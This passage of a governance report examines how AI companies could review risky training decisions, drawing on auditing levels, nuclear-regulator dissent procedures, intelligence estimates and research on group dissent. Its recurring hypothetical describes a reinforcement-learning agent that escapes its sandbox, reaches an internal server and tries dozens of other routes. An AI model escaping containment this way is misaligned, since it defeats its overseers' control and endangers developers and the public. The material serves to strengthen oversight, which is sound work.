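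The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. METR's work at Anthropic seems closest to AAL-2. But auditors would not routinely review decisions about training runs as the company makes them until AAL-3. In January 2026 the paper suggested AAL-3 might be feasible by early 2027 if companies and funders invested heavily, but called the date uncertain.

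The proposed rules on independence also become stricter at higher levels. Lead auditors should hold no shares in the company, and anyone who moves between a company and an audit firm should wait before working on that company's audits. An audit firm should not depend heavily on one client. Other industries often cap a single client's share of a firm's annual fees at 10% or 15%, though this may be impractical with so few frontier developers to audit. From AAL-3 upward, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit. The paper also proposes a separate body to inspect the auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones.

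The contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who know the practical problems well but also work for organisations that could carry out such audits. The plan's largest weakness as a form of review is that an auditor has no authority over the project, so a company could receive an excellent AAL-3 report and continue training regardless of its findings.

### A public body

A public body can have the power to stop a project, and the company can't dismiss it. Naval Reactors, the US Navy's nuclear propulsion organisation, shows that a government unit can also have deep technical knowledge. It belongs jointly to the Navy and the Department of Energy, and is responsible for reactors from research and design through to disposal. The fleet runs the reactors within limits set by an independent division of the organisation. The director of Naval Reactors serves for at least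 eight years, whereas members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group have one-year terms.

By 2003 the nuclear navy had accumulated more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Its regulator, Naval Reactors, is closely involved in the work it regulates. The technical staff are responsible for the safety requirements and also check compliance, and they understand the reactors because they helped create them. A government that wanted a similar regulator for AI would need many years to build that expertise.

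*Frontier AI Auditing* warns against relying entirely on governments, which may lack the technical skill and staff or move too slowly. But it accepts that AAL-4 would probably require government involvement, because private auditors can't enforce their findings or see national security information.

A regulator that is short of specialists may use those of the company it regulates. The US Federal Aviation Administration had Boeing employees do certification work on its behalf, including on the 737 MAX, two of which crashed, in 2018 and 2019. These reviewers knew the design and exercised public authority, but Boeing paid them. They had the same problem as the shuttle's safety staff, who depended on the programme they checked.

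Gomez and colleagues cite the 737 MAX as a case in which audits found that staff systematically failed to follow documented procedures. They give the case one sentence and two sources, one of which concerns the aftermath of a separate incident in January 2024. Their discussion is weak evidence on whether delegation contributed to the crashes.

### One decision under the five arrangements

Suppose an agent in a reinforcement learning run escapes its sandbox on Monday and reaches an internal server. Engineers close the hole within a day. The model is improving quickly, and on Wednesday the project team asks to extend the run by three weeks. Few people have read the logs, which show that the agent tried dozens of other routes before it found the open one. The reviewers need to determine whether the engineers have removed the danger or only closed one escape route.

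A safety team within research would probably find the failed attempts. Its members could search the logs on Tuesday and run the latest checkpoint against the repaired sandbox. But if the head of research decided that the repair was sufficient, the team could not block or appeal the decision unless the company had given it a veto or a route to the board.

Internal auditors could demand the same logs without asking the head of research. A six-week review would end after the extended run had finished, so they would have to do a quicker one. They might establish by Friday that the project team had skipped a compulsory pause, and tell the board. They would be less likely to recognise what the failed attempts showed about the model.

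A board committee could press the full board to stop the run, but its decision would depend on the briefing it received. A memo stating that engineers had "found and closed the vulnerability" would be accurate but would omit the attempts to exploit it. The committee's own staff could correct the omission only if they had access to the logs and enough time to read them between the request on Wednesday and the approval on Thursday.

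An outside assessor might recognise the behaviour from having seen it at another company, but if the contract covered only the finished model, the company might never mention the escape. An assessor embedded in the run would be more likely to hear about it. Neither could stop the extension, though the embedded assessor could publish a finding later, subject to redactions.

A regulator with powers over training could order a halt that no executive could reverse. But the regulator would first have to learn of the escape, and the company might have no duty to report an incident confined to its own servers. Legal action is even slower. California, for example, sued OpenAI four months after the break-in at Hugging Face.

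The Columbia investigators' rule on waivers could combine the safety team's knowledge with the board's authority. If company policy requires effective containment, the project team is in effect asking for an exception to it. Under the rule, someone outside the project would decide whether the escape was an anomaly and whether to allow the exception. This would guard against treating the escape as an ordinary fault, which is how OpenAI's staff treated the outage in early July.

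That person would have to understand the logs, so should work close to the research teams. The board committee should appoint that person, control the budget and hear appeals from either side. Outside assessors could then compare a list of all the exceptions with the raw logs to look for escapes that nobody had classified as such.

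## How can dissent and reasons be put on record?

A board committee can hear an appeal only if it learns that somebody disagreed, and outside assessors can't judge a past decision unless the company recorded its reasons. NASA lets staff take a dispute up a chain of command that bypasses the project manager. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors, has a more formal procedure that ends in a written reply.

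### The nuclear regulator's procedure

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had a procedure for "differing professional opinions" in one form or another since about 1980, according to the transcript of a meeting at the NRC (2002). These opinions are disagreements with a technical, legal or policy position that the agency has already adopted. Employees and contractors can file one, but commissioners and some confidential or policy-making appointees can't. Staff who object to a draft document use a related procedure called non-concurrence. If their objection is rejected, they can file a differing opinion once the agency has issued the document.

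The directive from the NRC (2023) sets out these steps:

1. The employee normally discusses the disagreement with a supervisor first, then files a form. It states the agency's position, the employee's own view, the likely consequences if the agency doesn't change course, and some alternatives.
2. A programme manager checks within 10 business days that the case belongs in the procedure, and may try to settle it informally.
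3. The agency appoints a panel, normally of three people, including one from a list the employee may supply. No member should have authority over the employee or, as far as possible, have helped form the disputed position.
4. The panel and the employee agree on a short summary of the issues, which fixes the scope of the review. The panel may not weigh the employee's qualifications or motives.
5. The panel reports its conclusions to a decision-maker, who isn't bound by them. The decision-maker replies to the employee in writing, with reasons that an independent reader can follow and any follow-up actions.
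6. An employee who is still dissatisfied has 15 business days to appeal to the agency's executive director or, for some offices, to the commissioners. Contractors can't appeal.

The agreed summary is useful because it stops the panel from answering an easier question than the one the employee asked. The procedure is weaker at the next step, because the decision-maker who rules on the panel's report normally heads the office that issued the disputed document and so may lack the panel's independence.

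When a differing-opinion case closes, the NRC puts the filing, panel report, decision and any appeal into one file and keeps it for 30 years. If the employee asks for publication, managers decide whether to release the file and what to redact, and the employee's name can be left out of the public version. If someone filed a differing opinion about a paper sent to the commissioners, the file must be attached to the paper. The agency also records objections to drafts, called non-concurrences. A 2026 NRC paper on changes that would reduce direct inspection hours by 38% notes that staff considered a colleague's non-concurrence while writing it.

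The directive prohibits retaliation by managers or colleagues, and managers must make sure performance reviews don't count a dissent against anyone. An employee who suspects retaliation can complain to the agency's inspector general, among others. Dissenters must still carry out the work that follows from the final decision, even if they disagree with it.

### Speed

The 2023 directive allowed 135 business days for a decision and 77 more for an appeal. In March 2026 the NRC cut the target for a decision to 11 to 21 business days, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Non-concurrences, which had taken 59 business days, should now take 11 to 15. Staff assigned to a case will work on nothing else, and a screening tool ranks cases by importance to safety so that minor ones use fewer resources. The agency had been under pressure from Congress and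 a presidential order to work faster.

Two trials of the new process took an average of 7.5 business days. Both were non-concurrences, so they don't show that a panel can investigate a difficult differing opinion in 21 business days.

The old timetable allowed 135 business days, or about 27 weeks, to resolve a dissent, which could be too late to affect the decision that prompted it. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes a case at the Palo Verde nuclear plant, where one of a reactor's two emergency diesel generators exploded during a test. The licence allowed the reactor to run for 10 days with one generator. The NRC extended this to 21 days and then to 62, and some of its staff filed differing opinions. The panel supported several of their points, but a case that took the full 135 business days would end long after the 62 days had passed. An AI company that copied the old timetable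 would often answer a dissent after the training run had finished.

### Use, outcomes and fear of retaliation

NRC staff use the two procedures about ten times a year or less, although the agency makes thousands of decisions. In an internal review, *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, Harrison (2018) warns against reading much into such counts. Filings may fall because supervisors settle disagreements early or because staff are afraid. Many of the managers and staff he interviewed would keep the procedures even if no filing ever changed a decision, because they value giving staff a formal hearing.

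Panels often rule on a dissent point by point, so the outcome may be mixed. The NRC's *Columbia Generating Station White Finding DPO Panel Report* (2018), on an illegal shipment from a nuclear plant in Washington State, labels each objection substantiated or unsubstantiated. On one point, the panel could not understand why inspectors had accepted the plant's check for similar problems elsewhere. A researcher calculating a heed rate would also need the final decisions, since a decision-maker can reject the panel's findings.

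Surveys give conflicting pictures of how safe it is to dissent. The NRC (2014) surveyed the 12 current employees who had filed differing opinions. All nine who replied said management had heard their views, and eight thought the panel was sufficiently knowledgeable, independent and impartial. But the survey left out anyone who had resigned, including any who may have left because of how the agency treated them.

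*Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (Government Executive, 2014) describes a much bleaker survey of staff who had formally objected. Three quarters reported poor performance reviews afterwards, 63% felt excluded from work activities, and a quarter reported verbal abuse. Only 32% said the agency had fully considered their views before deciding. The inspector general's office confirmed several of the complaints about performance reviews. The two surveys may cover different procedures, so it would be wrong to treat one as a correction of the other.

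Employees who have never dissented also notice what happens to those who do. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns on nuclear safety and often criticises the NRC, reports in *Fission Stories #194* on a survey of the whole workforce taken some time after 2005. In it, 15% said they would not use the procedure and nearly a fifth expected it to have negative repercussions. As Harrison points out, a valid objection improves a decision only if the person who holds it chooses to raise it and the process then reaches a sound conclusion. Fear of retaliation can stop employees from raising objections.

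### Dissents in intelligence estimates

American intelligence agencies produce National Intelligence Estimates jointly. An agency that disagrees with a judgement can have its alternative view printed beside the majority's, under its own name, and nobody has to reply to it.

The best-known example is the October 2002 estimate, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*. Most agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme and, if left unchecked, would probably have a weapon within the decade. They based this partly on Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which they thought were for centrifuges to enrich uranium.

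In the 2002 US intelligence estimate on Iraq, the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research agreed that Saddam Hussein wanted nuclear weapons, but it did not find a compelling case that he had restarted an organised programme. It thought the aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were probably for artillery rockets. It declined to predict when Iraq might have a weapon because it saw no convincing evidence of a programme to base a forecast on. The Department of Energy shared the doubts about the tubes but still believed that Iraq was rebuilding its programme. Because the estimate recorded these positions separately, later readers could see which step of the argument each agency rejected.

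After the invasion, American inspectors found no evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. In its 2004 report on prewar intelligence, the Senate Intelligence Committee sided with the bureau on the nuclear evidence. Because the dissent was in writing, the committee could compare two arguments from before the war without relying on officials' memories of what they had believed. The record also shows that the bureau did not dissent from another wrong judgement, that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons, which prevents anyone from crediting the bureau with more foresight than it had.

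The dissent had little chance of changing the decision. The Bush administration was already preparing for war, and senators, not the president, had requested the estimate. Congress authorised the use of force within eleven days of its completion. The bureau had argued only that the nuclear evidence was inadequate, which would not reassure someone who thought even a small chance of an Iraqi bomb justified war. The claims about chemical and biological weapons also went undisputed.

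The way officials presented the dissent reduced its influence further. The public version of the estimate mentioned that some specialists doubted the purpose of the tubes, but left out the bureau's name and broader objection. The bureau's doubts about a report that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa were in an annex. President Bush repeated the uranium claim in his January 2003 State of the Union address, and White House officials later said neither he nor his national security adviser had read the whole estimate.

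### What staff can report at AI companies

An employee of an AI company may want to report that someone broke a rule, or to object to a technical judgement that did not break any rule. The difference is similar to that between a compliance audit and a safety assessment. For example, company policy might require staff to test a sandbox by attacking it, and an engineer might object that their attack was too weak to prove anything. An investigator who found that staff had carried out the attack as required would close the case without answering the engineer's objection.

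Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective since July, lets staff report possible violations anonymously or under their own names. They can choose between the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, and at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, a board member must be among the possible recipients. Anthropic promises to investigate, document its findings and protect the reporter from retaliation. The board receives a quarterly update on all reports, including those the company could not substantiate.

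Anthropic's process for preparing Risk Reports is better suited to technical disagreements. The company asks employees to comment on weak methods and gaps in the analysis, and sends their comments with the draft to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. These two normally decide whether the assessment is adequate, and pass their decision and the comments to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. If the argument for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that rival models already pose, the board and the trust must approve the report themselves.

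This gives the overseers a record of internal criticism, but usually after the decision. The policy doesn't require the executives to answer the comments or publish them. By contrast, Anthropic asks outside reviewers, where it uses them, to publish any disagreements with a report's key claims and explain them. Risk Reports appear only every three to six months, which is too slow for an objection to a training run that managers are about to approve.

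OpenAI's Preparedness Framework directs employees to the company's Raising Concerns Policy if they suspect a violation of the framework or have concerns about how the company is implementing it. An objection to a particular risk estimate might count as a concern about implementation, but OpenAI promises in the framework to investigate and correct only violations. The dissent report that OpenAI introduced in September 2026 suits technical objections better, but the company assigns it to one employee, and published accounts don't mention a right for others to add their own.

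California's SB 53 requires large developers to give staff who manage the most serious safety risks an anonymous channel for reporting violations of the law or specific and substantial dangers to the public. The channel probably wouldn't cover a disagreement over the size of a risk, such as when an engineer puts the chance of a model escaping at 6% and colleagues put it at 3%.

| Channel | Broken rules | Technical disagreement | Response |
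|---|---|---|---|
| NRC differing professional opinion | No; misconduct goes to the inspector general | Yes, about an adopted position | Written decision with reasons, and an appeal for employees |
| NRC non-concurrence | Not its purpose | Yes, about a draft | Decision with reasons |
| Anthropic noncompliance report | Yes | Only if it involves a possible violation | Investigation, and an update to the board |
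| Anthropic comments on Risk Reports | Not their purpose | Yes | None required |
| OpenAI Raising Concerns Policy | Yes | Possibly, as a concern about implementation | Investigation of violations |
| OpenAI dissent report | Not its purpose | Yes, from an assigned author | Reply from the training team |

### A model decision record

In the invented example of the agent that escaped its sandbox on a Monday, engineers closed the hole within a day. On Wednesday 3 March 2027, the project team asks for three more weeks of training, from 5 to 26 March, and seven analysts in a review unit assess the request.

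The analysts all estimate the probability that an agent will reach any system outside its sandbox by 26 March if training continues under the majority's conditions. Each analyst writes down a figure alone, then the group meets and everyone writes down a second one.

| Analyst | Before discussion | After discussion | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 2% | Continue |
| B | 3% | 4% | Continue |
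| C | 5% | 5% | Continue |
| D | 10% | 5% | Continue |
| E | 20% | 8% | Continue |
| F | 6% | 6% | Wait |
| G | 40% | 35% | Wait |

The rest of the record fits on a page.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Majority recommendation (A to E) | Continue if the repaired sandbox withstands an attack by staff, and pause after any new contact with an outside system. |
| What would change the majority's view | The staff attack succeeds, or the agent's escape attempts become more frequent. |
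| Dissent by F | An escape is unlikely, but an alert can take six hours to reach someone who can stop the run. An agent could do serious damage in that time. |
| What would change F's view | A drill in which staff stop the run within ten minutes. |
| Dissent by G | The logs show dozens of other attempted routes, and engineers have closed only one. The agent will probably find another. |
| What would change G's view | Staff try every route in the logs with the latest checkpoint, and all of them fail. |
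| Decision-maker's reply | Approved. F is right about the delay, so training restarts only after a successful drill. Testing every route would take nine days. Staff will test the 12 that the agent tried most often before the restart, and the others during the run. I accept the risk that one of the untested routes is open. |
| Date for checking the forecasts | 9 April, after staff have had two weeks to examine the logs. |

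The median of the final estimates is 5% and the mean is 9.3%. Neither figure shows that one analyst puts the chance of an escape at about one in three. Even the full list of estimates wouldn't reveal F's dissent, because F agrees with the majority about the probability but disagrees about the consequences. The record therefore has to include the analysts' reasons as well as their estimates.

The reply also changes the conditions of the run, so the analysts should have a chance to revise their figures before training restarts. The record should keep both the original and revised figures. Otherwise G could fairly say in April that the forecast was about a different run.

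If no agent escapes, G was not necessarily wrong, because G also thought that outcome was more likely. The company can begin to judge whose estimates are reliable only after collecting many such forecasts. In April, it can still check narrower questions, such as whether staff held the drill and whether any of the untested routes was open.

### Choices in designing the record

If analysts record their estimates before discussion as well as after, readers can see whose estimates changed. In the example, E's estimate falls from 20% to 8%. E may have learned something about the repair or may have given in to more senior colleagues, so E should add a sentence explaining the change. Discussion is still worth having, because one analyst may know a fact that the others lack.

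Named dissents let the decision-maker question the dissenter and let the company track each analyst's forecasts over time, but they also make retaliation easier. As a compromise, the NRC lets a manager file on behalf of an employee who wants to remain confidential. It sends anonymous filings to other channels.

Confidentiality is hard to maintain in a small group. *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018) describes a study of retaliation at the NRC by Renee Pedersen, who had managed the agency's dissent procedures for years. When Lochbaum requested a copy, the NRC withheld some dissenters' survey answers because readers might have identified who wrote them. In a review unit of seven, colleagues would recognise an analyst labelled G from the argument alone. An AI company could use names in the internal record and fixed code letters in any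 published version, so outsiders could still follow each analyst's forecasts.

An open record lets outsiders check the decision, but it may expose security flaws and make analysts more guarded. The NRC restricts access while a case is open and considers publication afterwards, and the US drug regulator has published some of its reviewers' disputes. For a training run, the company could send the full record to the board immediately and release a redacted version once the flaws are fixed. On the day of the decision, it could also publish a cryptographic hash of the record, a short code computed from the text. The hash would reveal any later change without disclosing the contents.

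The most important question is probably whether decision-makers must answer a dissent. According to Harrison, decision-makers at the US drug regulator must write a memo explaining why they departed from a recommendation. The 2002 estimate carried no such requirement, so officials could use the majority's conclusion without saying what was wrong with the bureau's argument. Having to write a reply at least makes a decision-maker read the dissent, though it doesn't guarantee a good decision.

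Waiting for a reply to each dissent delays decisions, and OpenAI already worries that its advisory group might "filibuster". The NRC limits the burden by refusing to reopen a settled issue without significant new information. An AI company could set short deadlines for both the dissent and the reply, and let the decision-maker act first in an emergency and explain within a few days. But when the request is to extend a risky run, waiting for the reply is reasonable because training can stay paused while the decision-maker writes it.

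## Does recorded dissent improve judgement?

A written dissent shows later readers what a reviewer thought at the time. It may also improve the decision by making the group discuss its evidence more thoroughly or by making people think harder about reasons they have to write down. Psychologists and economists have mostly studied disagreement within a group, the duty to give reasons, and the prospect of publication separately. None of the studies below compares technical reviews that kept a decision record with reviews that didn't, so they provide only indirect evidence for keeping such records.

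### When each member knows something different

Companies ask groups to decide because several people know more than one person does. Researchers use hidden-profile tasks to test whether groups use that extra knowledge. Each member has some facts that the others lack, and the facts they all share point to the wrong answer. The group can find the right answer only by combining what its members know.

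In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues asked students in Munich to choose a pilot for an airline from four candidates. The full file listed ten good or bad points about each candidate, and each student saw six of the ten.

| Candidate | Full file | What each student saw |
|---|---|---|
| C | 7 good, 3 bad | 3 good, 3 bad |
| A, B and D (each) | 4 good, 6 bad | 4 good, 2 bad |

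Every student saw all the strengths of A, B and D but only two of their six faults. Every student also saw all of C's faults, but most of C's strengths were divided among the three members. In trials beforehand, 87% of people with the full file chose C, compared with 11% of those with a partial one.

The students studied their files for 25 minutes, wrote down which candidate they preferred and handed everything back. The researchers then formed groups of three based on those preferences. They told each group that one candidate was clearly the best and that its members had partly different information, and asked for a unanimous choice. Other groups received the full file. The researchers discarded 14 groups because of faulty videotapes, which left 135.

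| Group at the start | Chose C | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All prefer the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 | 7% |
| Members disagree, and nobody prefers C | 12 of 46 | 26% |
| Members disagree, and one prefers C | 26 of 42 | 62% |
| Every member has the full file | 19 of 19 | 100% |

The groups in the second row did better even though every member started out wrong. While arguing about A, B and D, they brought up facts about C.

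That result is also fragile, because if one fewer of those 46 groups had chosen C, the difference from the unanimous groups would not have been statistically significant at the usual 5% level. About three quarters of the 46 groups still chose the wrong pilot. The gain from having one member who already preferred C was larger and had stronger statistical support, but the researchers couldn't assign that preference at random. Students who liked C on partial evidence may have differed from the others in ways that also made them useful in a discussion.

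The videotapes help explain the effect of disagreement. Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for unanimous groups, and mentioned 71% of the available facts instead of 54%. They also spent less of their time repeating facts that everyone knew or that supported the speaker's own choice. One unanimous group stopped once its members found that they agreed, without mentioning any facts.

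Longer meetings alone probably wouldn't produce the same benefit, since Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite several earlier experiments in which more intense discussion didn't improve decisions. Extra discussion seems to help when it also becomes less one-sided. The amount of disagreement made no difference, as groups in which two members agreed and one dissented did as well as groups in which all three differed.

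Earlier experiments were less encouraging. When Stasser and Titus introduced the hidden-profile task in 1985, they expected disagreement to help, but 12% of their divided groups found the best answer, against 24% of the others. They had tried to create disagreement by giving people different facts, but at most 15 of their 57 groups ended up with the intended split, so the experiment was a poor test of whether disagreement helps. In a 2002 study by Brodbeck and others, the best answer was found by none of the unanimous groups, 5% of the groups with a single dissenter, and half of the groups in which everyone disagreed. However, every group in which everyone disagreed included someone who had preferred the best answer from the start.

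A review of a training run can have the same structure. Suppose three reviewers all know that engineers have repaired a sandbox and that the model is improving. One also knows that alerts take hours to reach anyone, another that the agent tried dozens of ways out, and the third that staff attacked the repaired sandbox with an old checkpoint. Each might reasonably vote to continue based on what they know, because the facts are alarming only in combination. The experiments give a reason to collect each reviewer's view in writing before the meeting, as in the model decision record, because written disagreement is harder to smooth over early in the meeting. Asking each reviewer to list facts the others may not have seen would probably help as much.

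### Genuine dissenters and appointed ones

A company can't count on somebody disagreeing, so OpenAI assigns a dissent report. This resembles the old practice of appointing a devil's advocate to argue against the favoured option, whatever they believe.

Research generally favours devil's advocacy over ordinary planning. Valacich and Schwenk's *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision* summarises earlier studies as showing that groups using either devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry outperform groups that simply receive an expert's recommendation. In dialectical inquiry, someone builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions. Schwenk pooled the experiments on both techniques in a 1990 meta-analysis, which Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite as evidence that contrived disagreement raises the quality of group decisions. They add that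 these techniques impose a structure on the discussion, and the structure could account for some of the gain.

A devil's advocate does worse than a sincere dissenter. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes an experiment comparing the two in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Each participant considered how much compensation to award in a legal case and exchanged arguments with others, whose contributions the researchers had written in advance. Two of the others shared the participant's preference for a low award, and a third, person B, argued for a high one. Some participants believed this was B's real opinion, while others knew that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were identical in both cases, so any difference in the participants' thinking had to come from whether they believed B was sincere.

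An earlier study by Nemeth's group found that a devil's advocate mostly prompted people to think of more support for the view they already held. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) then compared a genuine dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate, one known to believe the assigned position, one known to reject it, and one whose real view was unknown. The researchers counted and rated the solutions people came up with, and found that the genuine dissenter prompted more and better solutions than any of the devil's advocates.

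The first of these three kinds matters most for a company, because an obvious remedy is to assign the dissent report to an employee who opposes the run. On this evidence, appointing a sincere critic doesn't restore the full benefit, perhaps because colleagues can attribute the criticism to the role. It may be better to let such employees dissent under their own names and assign the report only for runs that nobody opposes.

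Managers respond much as students do. In Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey's *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), 201 employees and managers from companies and public bodies worked in groups of three. Some groups agreed at the start and others were divided, and some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate. The researchers measured whether groups looked mainly for information that supported their favoured option. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did, and the results suggest that confidence was part of the reason.

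These comparisons probably understate the value of a good dissent report. Nemeth's design holds the arguments constant to isolate the effect of sincerity, so it leaves out the main thing an assigned critic at an AI company can contribute, which is new evidence. A log showing that a monitor was off for a week is just as informative whether or not the critic who found it personally opposes the run.

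### Disagreement at the top of a company

Dissent looks less helpful in studies of real management teams than in the experiments. Samba, Van Knippenberg and Miller, in *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes*, combined the findings of earlier research on senior managers who disagree about their firm's strategy. According to Rice Business' *When Conflict Leads to Worse Outcomes*, the pooled data linked such disagreement to poorer decisions and weaker firm performance. Almost all of the 78 papers they drew on had predicted that it would help. Managers who left a meeting feeling that they had been in a fight stopped listening to each other and shared less of what they knew, whereas disagreement in the pilot experiment had drawn information out.

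Cause and effect are hard to separate here, since a firm in trouble gives its managers more to disagree about. Also, two executives who want to take a company in different directions may both have the facts right, and each has a department to defend, while reviewers who disagree about whether a sandbox is secure can at least run a test. But a review that became a contest between the safety team and the research team would be much more like the boardrooms than the laboratory.

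Teams may benefit more if the dissenter has some say in the outcome. De Dreu and West (2001), in *Minority dissent and team innovation*, proposed that a dissenting minority makes a team more innovative only when its members take a real part in decisions, and their two studies supported this. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues are wary of studies in this area that rely on people's memories of how much they disagreed, because a team that did well may remember its arguments as productive. But they cite experimental evidence that groups with a norm of critical discussion solve hidden profiles more often. That finding is useful for a standing review unit, which can't choose new members for every decision but can encourage critical discussion in its meetings.

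### Having to give reasons

Requiring a written reply to each dissent is based on the assumption that people judge better when they have to explain themselves. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews the experiments and concludes that this holds only under fairly narrow conditions. People think more self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it, and if they don't know what their audience wants to hear. The audience should also be well informed, interested in accuracy and in how people reached their opinions, and entitled to ask for their reasons.

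Without those conditions, accountability can make judgement worse. People who know their audience's opinion tend to move towards it, which saves them the effort of thinking, and those who have already committed themselves look for ways to defend what they did. Accountability can also make people give weight to irrelevant details because they do not want to be caught ignoring anything.

An analyst who writes down an estimate before hearing what the chief executive prefers roughly meets the conditions, but a decision-maker who has to answer a dissent after approving a run does not. That decision-maker will probably defend the decision better without improving it. The reply would do more good if the decision-maker drafted it before approving or refusing the run. The decision-maker should also know about the duty to reply from the start of the project, so that it can influence the decision as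 well as the wording of the reply.

The review also favoured holding people accountable for how they reached a judgement rather than for results, since answering for results may make them defensive. But in a later forecasting tournament, described in *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty* (2017), Chang, Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to answer for their reasoning, their accuracy, both or neither over ten months. Those who answered for their accuracy forecast better than those who answered for their reasoning, and the gap grew with time, though those who answered for their reasoning shared more useful knowledge. A decision record can support both kinds of accountability by keeping the reasons alongside forecasts that somebody later checks. However, the tournament had many questions that resolved within months, while serious escapes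 from a sandbox are rare enough that an analyst might wait years for useful feedback.

### What publication did at the Federal Reserve

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates at the US central bank, provides the best natural experiment on publicity. In 1993 its members learned that staff had been keeping verbatim transcripts of their meetings, and the committee agreed to publish them after five years. Economists can therefore compare meetings where members thought they were speaking privately with meetings where they knew their words would eventually be published.

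*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) found that members voiced disagreement with chairman Alan Greenspan's proposed interest rate less often once they knew their discussions would be published. Spoken disagreement is a more sensitive measure than the formal vote, because a member may raise a doubt, fail to persuade anyone and then vote with the majority. Publication exposed these doubts for the first time, whereas the votes were already public.

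Hansen, McMahon and Prat used software to sort the committee's speech into topics for *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018). They compared newer members with veterans before and after the change, because they expected newcomers, who had more of a reputation to build, to react more strongly to being watched. After the change, the newcomers came better prepared, covering more topics and referring to more data when the committee discussed the state of the economy. But they took less part in the debate over what to do about interest rates.

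The two findings are compatible because publicity affects preparation and debate differently. Members have more reason to prepare before a meeting if future readers will notice who had done the reading. But challenging the chairman during the meeting becomes riskier, because being wrong or looking isolated does more harm when it is public. The same change can therefore produce better-informed speeches and fewer arguments.

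Hansen and colleagues also measured how much newcomers influenced the topics their colleagues later discussed, and concluded from this that the gain in preparation outweighed the loss of debate. Such influence is a reasonable measure of whether people were worth listening to, but it doesn't show that the committee set better interest rates. Both studies also depend on one change at one institution under a dominant chairman. In early 1994 the committee began announcing its interest rate decisions straight after its meetings, which makes it harder to attribute all the later changes to the transcripts.

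An AI company could commit to publishing each analyst's written assessment, with any dangerous details removed, while keeping the discussion confidential. The analysts would then have a reason to prepare well and could still raise half-formed ideas in the meeting. A written dissent would need a different kind of protection, because keeping the discussion confidential wouldn't shield its author.

### One strong supporter, or one strong objector

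Some organisations act on a minority view as well as recording it. In *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation*, Malenko, Nanda and colleagues report that many venture capital firms will invest in a young start-up if one partner strongly supports it, even if the others are unconvinced. The same firms tend to want broader agreement before they invest in more mature companies. They say the looser rule helps them catch the few start-ups that succeed enormously, which often look odd at first. Because the paper reports what firms do and their reasons for doing it, it is weak evidence that the rule improves their returns.

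The reasoning depends on how much harm a mistake does. Suppose a fund puts $1 million into each of 20 start-ups, of which 19 fail and one returns $100 million. The fund gets back five times what it invested. Each failure lost it $1 million, but turning down the successful start-up would have meant missing a $99 million profit. A rule that accepts many poor ideas is worth having if it also accepts the rare excellent one.

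A risky training run has the opposite pattern to a venture capital investment. Continuing usually brings a useful but limited gain, and very occasionally a disaster that mostly harms other people. Letting one enthusiast approve a run would apply the venture capital rule to a case where the rare large outcome is a loss. The equivalent rule for avoiding disasters lets one strong objector block a run, which is how the three vetoes in OpenAI's September guidelines work.

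A rule that lets any one of three executives stop a training run would also stop some safe runs. If each executive wrongly objected to 10% of safe runs, and they judged independently, they would stop 27% of safe runs (1 − 0.9³ = 0.271). A company under commercial pressure may not tolerate that for long, and may start appointing people who seldom object. It could cancel fewer safe runs by having an objection trigger a pause and a specified test, with cancellation only if the test goes badly.

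The two rules also differ in what an organisation can learn from using them. A venture capital firm eventually finds out whether a partner's enthusiasm was justified, because the company it funded either grows or fails. When an objector stops a training run, nobody sees what would have happened, so an objector who is always wrong can have the same record as one who has prevented a catastrophe, unless the organisation tests the claims behind the objection.

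### How far the results carry over

Of all these findings, the behaviour of unanimous groups seems the most likely to hold for engineers. People who discover that they agree have little reason to keep looking for contrary facts, and technical training doesn't change that. The percentages seem less likely to hold, because the students had to rely on memory, while reviewers can reopen their files. The students also knew that a correct answer existed and that their colleagues held pieces of it. Reviewers of a training run may not know that anyone has a decisive fact, and it may be in a log that none of them has read.

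Dissent also carries little risk in the laboratory. Participants met strangers for less than two hours, and nothing they said could affect their careers. At the nuclear regulator, by contrast, some staff expected a formal dissent to count against them. The Federal Reserve's committee is closer to expert review in this respect, since its members are specialists with reputations at stake. But it makes much the same kind of decision about eight times a year and can correct an interest rate at the next meeting, whereas a developer may not get a second attempt if a model escapes during training.

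AI companies could test some of this on themselves with little effort. A company could take the files of completed training runs, some with problems that are now known and some that went well, remove any mention of the outcome, and divide the evidence among groups of reviewers from teams that never worked on those runs. Half the groups would write down their estimates and reasons before talking, and the other half would start with discussion. The company could count how many groups in each half found the problems, and how many raised alarms about runs that had gone well.

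## Do review units improve decisions on large public projects?

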